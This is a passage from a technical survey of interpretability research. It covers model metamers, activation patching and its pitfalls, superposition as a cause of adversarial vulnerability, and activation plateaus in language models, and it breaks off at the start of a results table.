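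This network was a reasonably good classifier. It misclassified 29.5% of the ImageNet validation images, against 28.7% for VGG-19, a standard network of the time. ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, but a gradient search produced similar images for it, with scores that matched only approximately.

The abstract says these manipulations leave the hidden activations unchanged, which is too strong for the reversible network. Such a network cannot give two different images the same full activation at any layer. Only the 1,000 scores matched, so the experiment shows how little the scores reveal about the image, but not that the hidden layers were insensitive to its content. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards scores that predict the label. Once a few features are enough for that, using the others does not improve the objective.

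Later experiments matched activations in hidden layers. According to *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), it is straightforward to construct pairs of images that look completely different but have similar activations in the layer before the scores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically at many layers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activation at a chosen layer matched that of a natural image or sound. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. Because some networks have shortcuts that carry information around a layer, the researchers matched activations only where all the branches meet.

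People then sorted the visual metamers into 16 categories, with 22 participants for the first five image networks and 21 for another five trained on larger datasets. They did fairly well on metamers from early layers but were close to chance (about 6%) on those from the latest layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers like the originals. Twenty listeners had similar trouble with speech metamers when choosing from 793 words. The activations of metamer and original typically had a correlation close to 1, far above that of random pairs, so poor matching doesn't explain the result.

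Some of what a network ignores is irrelevant to the task, and it has to ignore such details to recognise anything. But Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks recognised them too, which suggests that each network also ignores some things that people and other networks don't. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this for convolutional networks, the older type of image network, because metamers optimised for several of them at once looked natural and were recognisable. Metamers optimised for groups of transformers were not recognisable, even when training had made the transformers robust to adversarial perturbations.

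Whether adversarial training helps depends on the test. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, of the remedies Feather and colleagues tried, adversarial training improved recognition the most, though a gap remained. Jacobsen (2019) found in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that robust classifiers were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to small changes that alter what an image really shows but not the network's answer. These findings are compatible because a network trained to ignore every change below a certain size will also ignore the small changes that matter, even if its metamers look more like the originals.

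### Explanations by example

Metamers and forged activations are found by search and are unlikely to occur in ordinary photographs. When images were retrieved by the similarity of their AlexNet activations, a photograph of a dog returned other dogs, and one of an elephant returned other elephants. One could therefore argue that explanation by example is safe as long as no one is trying to defeat it.

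Prototype networks are a good test because they build such explanations into the classifier. They learn a set of typical activations, called prototypes, and classify a new input by its similarity to them. The explanation is that this looks like that. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, misled one of these networks, ProtoPNet, with crafted noise and also with JPEG compression artifacts. Images are routinely compressed, so the problem can arise without an attacker. The explanation is in one sense entirely faithful, because the decision really is based on the similarity score. It misleads because a reader who sees two pictures side by side assumes they show similar things, when the network has only measured how close their activations are.

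Unaltered text can also have puzzling neighbours. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models and compared the activations at the last token. For an article about training for ice climbing, the nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B included a piece on Democrats' reactions to Donald Trump, a report about a Swedish prosecutor and a quiz on the Great British Bake Off. Although these texts seem unrelated, seven of the ten nearest were also among the ten nearest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a model from a different company. The likely link is that many of them end by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours were different from those at layer 10, and Wolfram and Schein found no obvious feature connecting them.

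The neighbours share some systematic property, but a reader would probably guess wrong about which one. The choice of layer also changes the explanation completely. Explaining a text by its neighbours therefore requires separate evidence of which shared property made them neighbours, and of whether the model uses that property for the behaviour in question.

### Agreement in part of an activation

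Many explanations use only part of an activation. A probe, for example, measures it along a single direction. Two activations that agree only along that direction are not guaranteed to be processed identically, because they may differ in any other direction and the later layers depend on the whole activation.

Researchers often check whether a direction matters by patching it. They run the model on input B, but replace the activation's component along a unit vector v with the value it has on input A:

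patched activation = a_B + (v·a_A − v·a_B)·v

If the output changes to what A would have given, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a network with three hidden units to show that this inference can fail. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is x. The first unit has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so only the third passes the input on.

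Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), leaving the third unit unchanged. The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses a difference in the first unit, which has no influence on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive. No real input produces the activation (3, 2, 1), but the result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction.

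Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Using the Mary and John task from the first section, they looked for where the model represents which of the two names comes first. They used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction that changes the answer most effectively when patched. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above that it favours the wrong name.

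| What the patch replaces | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole hidden activation of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

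Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. This is odd if the model normally stores the information in that direction. The discrepancy is possible because the layer turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no influence on anything later. There was no such discrepancy in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

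Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider such effects ordinary facts about how networks represent things. They argue that good explanations also fail the test behind the table's third row. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is obviously the third unit, (0, 0, 1). The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

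This counterexample depends on scaling. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but the rescaled vector gives an output of exactly 5, which removes it. The discrepancy also vanishes for the misleading direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network either way. The network has only one output number, so the test has only one direction to keep.

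Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The patch removed 46.7% of a preference but changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three patches of this strength together would flip it. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may not work for any other pair.

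The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 and flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. Whatever the effect is called, a successful patch along one direction is not enough to show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. To guard against this, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses directions that vary nearly independently, so that mixing values from two inputs is less likely to create an activation the model would never produce. It also patches only in the residual stream.

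### Comparing whole representations

Other research compares entire representations, usually from different networks, and recent results seem to contradict each other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function, but not the reverse. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that in networks with two linear layers, neither similar representations nor similar function guarantees the other. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer.

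The disagreement comes from the definitions. For Almudévar and Ortega, two representations are similar if they contain the same information about the input, and functionally similar if they contain the same information about the task. Braun and colleagues compare representations by the inner products between the hidden activations of all pairs of inputs, and they define function as the outputs the network computes. Suppose two networks both have the hidden activation h = x, but one outputs 2h and the other −h. Braun and colleagues would say that the networks have identical representations but different functions. Almudévar and Ortega would call the representations functionally similar, because a suitable last layer could extract the same answer from either.

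The information-based definition is very permissive for language models. If the last-token activation identifies the prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved, then the activations of any two such models contain the same information about the prompt, even if one model is untrained. Almudévar and Ortega therefore also define similarity relative to a limited family of functions, such as linear ones, and count only the information that those functions can extract from the representations. Two representations may then differ under linear functions but be equivalent under more flexible ones. A network's later layers also extract information from its activations, and may do so better or worse than the best function in the family.

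For single inputs, the results on double separation imply that the distance between two activations depends partly on arbitrary choices. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights leading into a hidden unit by 3 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 3 leaves the output the same for every input. If three inputs have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is the nearest neighbour of the first. After this change to the first unit, the activations are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the third is nearest. An explanation by nearest example would change even though the network computes the same function.

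Braun and colleagues show that requiring a two-layer linear network to be robust to noise in its input barely restricts how its hidden activations are arranged. They illustrate this by arranging the activations in the shape of an elephant. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights does restrict the arrangement. Theiss and colleagues similarly recover a unique arrangement under certain conditions by choosing the network with the smallest weights.

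None of this shows whether a particular network processes two particular inputs alike. Information measures are averages over a distribution of inputs, and an average can hide a rare exception. If the mean difference over a million pairs is 0.001, a single pair could still differ by 1,000. Linear networks have no abrupt changes of slope, so results about them don't show what happens where a real network has one. If both inputs are available, one can run the network on them and compare every later activation. An input nobody has run is harder to assess, because the answer depends on how the later layers behave around the known activation. Their output may stay nearly constant over a wide region around it or change sharply a short distance away.

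## Does superposition make networks sensitive to small changes?

A local Lipschitz constant measures how steep a network's later layers are, but not what makes them steep. One proposed cause is superposition, in which features share directions. Changing one feature then also changes the reading of others, and an attacker may be able to add up many such side effects.

### Five features in two dimensions

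Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input x is a list of n invented features. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

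Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the activation h. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product W_i·W_j, which measures how much the two directions overlap. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …), so its rebuilt value depends only on that feature. With superposition, some of the other entries in the row are nonzero, so other active features raise or lower the rebuilt value, an effect called interference.

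A space of m dimensions can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with m. Networks use this to store more features when each feature is active less often. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

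The smallest possible case shows why sparsity makes superposition worthwhile. Let two features share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only one feature is active, h is positive if it is the first and negative if it is the second. The network rebuilds both perfectly unless they are active together. If both equal 1, for example, h is zero and both are lost. When each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p²/3. Storing one feature and guessing a constant for the other gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.00003 if the features share the dimension and 0.0033 if one is dropped, about a hundred times as much. At p = 1, sharing has the larger error, 0.33 compared with 0.08.

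ReLU is essential here, because a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU sets negative interference to zero, and a negative bias b can also remove small positive interference. This works well on typical inputs, which have few active features, but much less well on an input that slightly activates hundreds of overlapping features. More training data with few active features would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even when such data is unlimited.

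### Adding up small overlaps

Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 others. Leaving the bias and ReLU aside, its reading is the dot product of x with the row (1, 0.05, …, 0.05). The largest shift that a perturbation of size ε can cause depends on how one measures size:

Euclidean length ε: √(1 + 400·0.05²)·ε ≈ 1.41ε

Every feature may move by up to ε: (1 + 400·0.05)·ε = 21ε

Without overlap, the shift would be ε in both cases. 401 directions spread evenly over 200 dimensions have a root-mean-square overlap of about 0.05, so an overlap of that size is not extreme. Some overlaps in a real layer would be negative, but the attacker can lower those features instead of raising them.

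Most of the gap between 1.41 and 21 comes from the total size of the change the attacker is allowed to make. Shifting 401 features by ε each is a change of Euclidean length about 20ε, and a change of that length to the one feature alone would already shift its reading by about 20ε. Superposition is dangerous mainly when an attacker can change many features at once without having to change each one less.

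The attacker changes the features directly in the toy model, but changes pixels in an image classifier. The classifier's earlier layers determine how many features a faint change to every pixel can alter, and by how much, so neither 1.41 nor 21 is an estimate for a real network.

Elhage and colleagues measured how vulnerable networks were to perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 10% of the average input's. Gradient searches for attacks worked poorly on very sparse data, because most of the ReLU units were at zero and had zero gradient. The researchers instead calculated the best attack on each feature and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

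That match has a geometric reason. If n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, every row of WᵀW has a squared length of n/m. The worst perturbation of length ε then shifts a reading by ε√(n/m). The squared error is ε²·n/m, which is proportional to n/m, the number of features per dimension. For the pentagon, n/m is 2.5.

Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much of the vulnerability of practical networks comes from superposition, since other theories can explain adversarial examples too. They also tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs perturbed to make it fail. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations whose length was 80% of the input's.

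### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. In the theoretical part of their case, they explain six known facts about adversarial examples in terms of superposition. For instance, they argue that perturbations look like noise because they act on many features that have nothing in common except an overlap with the target. This makes the hypothesis plausible, but most of these facts also have other explanations.

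Gorton and Lewis also ran experiments, which are more informative. They trained toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, with features active anywhere from 10% of the time to always. They then attacked each model with a single gradient step from a slightly noisy starting point. The step was again 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but it dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis suspect that how the features overlap matters, as well as how many there are.

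Making features rarer changes the test data as well as the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide part of superposition's effect on vulnerability, because fewer active features leave fewer ways to attack the network. Adversarial training gives a cleaner comparison, since it changes the network while sparsity stays fixed. With equal weight on clean and perturbed inputs, it made the toy models more robust and lowered their number of features per dimension. In one pair of models that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the ordinary one had about twice the average interference of the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension doesn't determine vulnerability by itself.

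To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they trained SAEs on its activations and used the reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. At the same number of active SAE features, the more robust networks had lower errors. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another change that would produce it. But the activations of robust networks might also vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not the features overlap.

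They also counted how many SAE features were active. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images altered by a many-step attack. This fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features at once. But a one-step attack raised the average only to 128, possibly because one-step attacks are generally weaker, so not all adversarial images show a large rise.

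Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. The ResNet results show that adversarial training changes something related to superposition, but it also changes many other properties of a network, so the results do not establish that superposition made the original network vulnerable.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

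Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether overlaps also determine what a successful attack looks like. In their toy task, the input contains evidence for k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must compress this evidence into m dimensions. Because the rule is known exactly, one can recalculate the right answer after each attack and exclude attacks that changed it.

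A network with four classes and two dimensions might use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) both to store the evidence for each class and to read its score. If the evidence is (0.5, 0.4, 0, 0), the activation is (0.5, 0.4), and the network answers class 1, which scores 0.5 to class 2's 0.4. Adding 0.2 to the evidence for class 3 cancels part of the evidence for class 1 and changes the activation to (0.3, 0.4). The network then answers class 2, although the right answer is still class 1. If every class had its own dimension, adding evidence for class 3 could never make class 2 win.

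In general, the perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that best moves the answer from class s to class t is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with the perturbations that a gradient search found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

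That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores and so holds for every linear network, with or without superposition. Independent researchers who repeated the toy experiments in 2026 found that attacks followed the formula just as closely when every class had its own dimension, although those attacks failed to change the network's answer. Superposition brings in unrelated classes, as in the example above, and this is how an attack can change the network's answer without changing which answer is correct.

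The effect on accuracy is better evidence. Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts when there were as many dimensions as classes. They also added classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed, a test the replication repeated. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions: original | Replication | 5 dimensions: original | Replication |
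| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The decline is steep in every column, although individual values differ by up to 19 percentage points. The replicators trained their networks for four times as many steps. They also ran the attacks from random starting points with repeated restarts, which the paper describes but the released code omits.

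Superposition may also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Rotating all the directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often different classes were active together in the training data. When the classes were active independently, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours were often active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. The replication confirmed the trend but not the exact rates. In the replication, classes active together could also collapse onto a shared direction when there were few dimensions, whereas the paper describes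 paired classes as becoming perpendicular.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. They used the overlaps between the class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect all the remaining classes. For example, an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

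These correlations show that overlaps shape the side effects of an attack, but not that the attack needed the overlaps to succeed. Results from an ordinary classifier suggest that it often doesn't. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Changing each colour value by at most 3 on the scale of 0 to 255 cut its accuracy from 94.1% to 3.7%. The network's last hidden layer has far more dimensions than there are classes, so crowding among the classes can't explain the drop, though features in earlier layers may well overlap. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

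### Patterns that really predict the label

A rival account attributes this sensitivity to the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function that turns the input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. On this view, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell cats from dogs. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns, and an attacker can change them without visibly altering the picture.

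They tested this with images that look mislabelled. They took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", with only an invisible perturbation to justify it. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

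With random target classes, the new network got 63.3% right. With a fixed rule, such as always relabelling dogs as cats, it got 43.7% right, even though the visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong class. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the experiment. A new network could not have learned to recognise real cats from the perturbations if they had been meaningless side effects of one network's weights.

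This is hard to explain if interference is only noise. Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits, so a network trained on the perturbations still learns something about the real classes. That is possible, but they did not test it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that whether a pattern is brittle depends on how the network represents it. The same pattern could be robust if its direction is perpendicular to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle if it overlaps with them.

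Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" to mean a pattern in the input that predicts the label, while Elhage and colleagues use it to mean a direction in an activation. A network could therefore pick up faint predictive patterns and store them in overlapping directions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes a related possibility, in which non-robust features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with the patterns behind robust features.

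Adversarial examples may also have more than one cause. Ilyas and colleagues say that other mechanisms may contribute. Crawford and colleagues compared the attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting weights. For perturbations of at most 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. For perturbations of at most 8, the share was 0.2%. They regard an attack as exploiting a bug in the network if it affects that network alone, and as changing predictive features if it also affects the others.

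The bugs occur where the network's error changes unusually sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes do little harm, cut the share of bugs from 40% to 16%. But it did not increase the size of perturbation needed to manipulate the predictive features.

In the toy experiments, interference from superposition produced attacks that transferred 5% of the time with one kind of training data and 98% of the time with another. Whether an attack transfers therefore doesn't show whether superposition or patterns in the data caused it.

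Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by a robust network, and found that ordinary training on them produced a fairly robust classifier. This suggested that the weakness came from the data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test, accuracy under attack was 42.2% for perturbations of up to 3, but only 2.0% for perturbations of up to 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. A network could evidently still learn brittle features from the rebuilt images, so the dataset alone does not determine a network's robustness.

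### Robust networks with more features

If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect adversarial training to reduce it in real networks as well. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this prediction. They trained an SAE on a layer and calculated each SAE feature's share p_i of the total activity. The effective number of features is then

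F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Two features with equal shares give F = 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give F = 1.38. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. If this ratio is above 1, the layer has more effective features than neurons and some interference is unavoidable.

Adversarial training as much as doubled F when networks had to distinguish two classes of small greyscale images, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten classes. Capacity also mattered, since networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, but the deep layers gained up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features for defence, while those without it have to prune features.

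This refutes the general prediction that robustness requires fewer effective features. The paper's abstract also says the result contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. The discussion leaves the causal question open, which is more defensible because F describes how activity is spread over SAE features, not how much their directions overlap or whether the overlaps affect the answer. If a layer of 100 neurons goes from 30 effective features to 60, all 60 can still be perpendicular. A robust network could also store more features in total while keeping the directions that decide the answer from overlapping with the others.

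The result still appears to conflict with that of Gorton and Lewis, who inferred from SAE reconstruction error that robust ResNet-18s have less superposition. The two findings might be compatible, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and is therefore a harder task for the same network than CIFAR-10. Under the pattern that Bereska and colleagues found, a harder task should reduce the number of features. Neither study tested this, and both depend on SAEs that may split one feature into several or miss some features.

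The claim that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability is therefore well supported in toy models, where researchers can change the amount of superposition and see vulnerability change with it. In ordinary networks, interference probably contributes to vulnerability alongside predictive patterns that people cannot see, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

### One disturbance, two errors

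Interference affects explanations as well as answers. If v_j is the direction for feature j and a_i is the strength of each feature i, reading the activation h along v_j gives

v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i(v_j·v_i)

where the sum covers all the other features. Suppose feature j is absent, so that a_j = 0, and it overlaps by 0.05 with 400 others. If a perturbation raises each of those by 0.05, the reading along v_j increases by 400·0.05·0.05 = 1. A probe that reads this direction now reports a feature at full strength, although the feature is absent and no other feature has moved by more than 0.05.

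A later layer that uses the same direction receives the same false signal. If j is a feature for teapots, the same 400 small changes may cause the network to output "teapot" and the explanation to give a teapot as the reason. The explanation would then describe the later layers correctly but the picture incorrectly, as with the photographs altered to have another photograph's activation.

Either error can occur without the other, because the network and the tool can filter the signal differently. A ReLU unit in the network with a bias of −0.5 passes on half of the false reading, while an SAE unit with a bias of −1.2 passes on none of it. The answer may then change while the explanation stays the same. The opposite can happen if the network's later layers suppress the disturbance but the tool does not.

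If Ilyas and colleagues are right about a particular attack, the high reading reflects a real pattern in the pixels that predicts the label, though nobody can see it. They conclude that as long as networks rely on such patterns, an explanation cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. We cannot tell this case from interference by the reading alone, because both can produce a value of 1 along the same direction.

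## What happens in activation space between the observed points?

Real inputs produce only scattered points in activation space. How the later layers process the points between them matters for explaining new inputs and for experiments that change activations directly.

Interference is a reason to expect later layers to be insensitive to small changes in an activation. If nothing removed the false readings that overlapping features cause, they would accumulate from layer to layer, so a network that computes with such features should need some kind of error correction. To look for signs of it, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random directions, keeping their length fixed, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities barely changed until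 the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau around them.

A 40-degree rotation moves an activation a long way, by 2·sin(20°), or 0.68, times its length. Within such a plateau, the smoothness assumption holds much better than adversarial examples would suggest, at least for random changes. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, warned that the result may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations. A commenter added that the same result could arise without superposition.

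### Straight lines and rotations

Researchers explore the space between activations in two ways. Interpolation follows the straight line from one activation A to another, B:

a(t) = A + t·(B − A), with t running from 0 to 1

Rotation turns an activation a towards a perpendicular direction u of length 1:

a(θ) = cos θ·a + sin θ·‖a‖·u

Activations on a straight line between two activations of equal length are shorter than either endpoint. If the endpoints are perpendicular, the midpoint is only 0.71 times as long, and the model might respond to the reduced length rather than to the change of direction. Rotating one activation into the other avoids this problem because it keeps the length constant.

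Two months after the GPT-2 report, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to describe plateaus as regions with boundaries and to describe how they develop. Janiak and colleagues interpolated between the last-token activations of two prompts after the first layer and ran the rest of the model at 50 points between them. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. For similar prompts, such as two describing a book giving off a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that similar prompts share a region and dissimilar ones occupy different regions. They plot change as a share of the total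 difference between the two outputs, so the output may still change along a flat stretch, but only by a small part of that total.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. The curve was almost straight with random starting weights, so the regions come from training and not from the architecture alone.

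The regions also appear far larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network. Along a path that seemed to cross one boundary, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone switched sign, and each switch roughly marks the edge of a piece. This evidence is indirect because nobody measured the regions' size, but it suggests that a gradient map can keep changing from piece to piece while the output stays nearly constant.

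In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer made the flat stretches flatter and the jump steeper. Holding the outputs of the MLP layers fixed at their average along the path removed the plateaus completely, while doing the same to the attention outputs had little effect.

### Slopes that give no warning

A toy calculation shows that small changes at each layer can add up to an abrupt one. Suppose each layer moves a position t between two activations to 3t² − 2t³, which is slightly closer to the nearer end.

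| Starting position | After one layer | After six layers | Slope after six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.998 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At position 0 the slope is zero, so a linear extrapolation predicts that the output will never change. Even from 0.4, close to the boundary, it predicts an output of about 0.04 at 0.6, where the true value is 0.998. From the middle of the boundary it overestimates the output, predicting 6.2 at position 1. Shinkle and Heimersheim found the same pattern in the real model, where the MLP layers' slopes were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. A local Lipschitz constant also misses the steep change if its neighbourhood stops short of the boundary.

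Attribution patching, which multiplies a gradient by the difference between two activations, is vulnerable to this error. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tried a similar estimate on Qwen3-32B. They reworded multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly, then used the gradient halfway through the model to predict whether the answer would change. The model got 193 of the 2,394 rewordings wrong, but the linear estimate almost never predicted a change of answer. It also ranked the cases poorly, placing a failing case above a surviving one 68% of the time, compared with 87% for the original margin alone.

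Something other than a plateau could also explain this, because the estimate used only the last token's activation and a rewording changes other tokens' activations too. The gradient was more accurate when fewer layers remained. On another set of questions, replacing the activation after layer 54 of 64 changed the margin by 0.90 on average, and the gradient's estimate was off by 0.18. Averaging the gradient along the line between the two activations cut the error to 0.13, but this takes many more gradient calculations and requires knowing the second activation in advance.

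### Directions that leave the plateau sooner

If plateaus come from error correction, the model should suppress diffuse noise but still respond to real features. Heimersheim and Mendel reported something like this in GPT-2, where moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then found that the comparison was flawed, because moving from one activation towards another also subtracts the original, which has a large effect of its own. When they used directions that didn't subtract the original, the difference nearly disappeared, and Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in the earlier result.

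A more careful test came from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated activations at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. Their main candidates for features were contrastive directions, each of which is the average difference between activations on matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They also rotated towards mixtures of two directions. Let x be the amount of one direction present when the plateau breaks, divided by the amount that breaks it alone, and let y be the same for the other. They fitted the exponent p in

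xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions breaks the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone, so neither is special. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further. A response with p = 2 can single out at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
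| --- | --- | --- |
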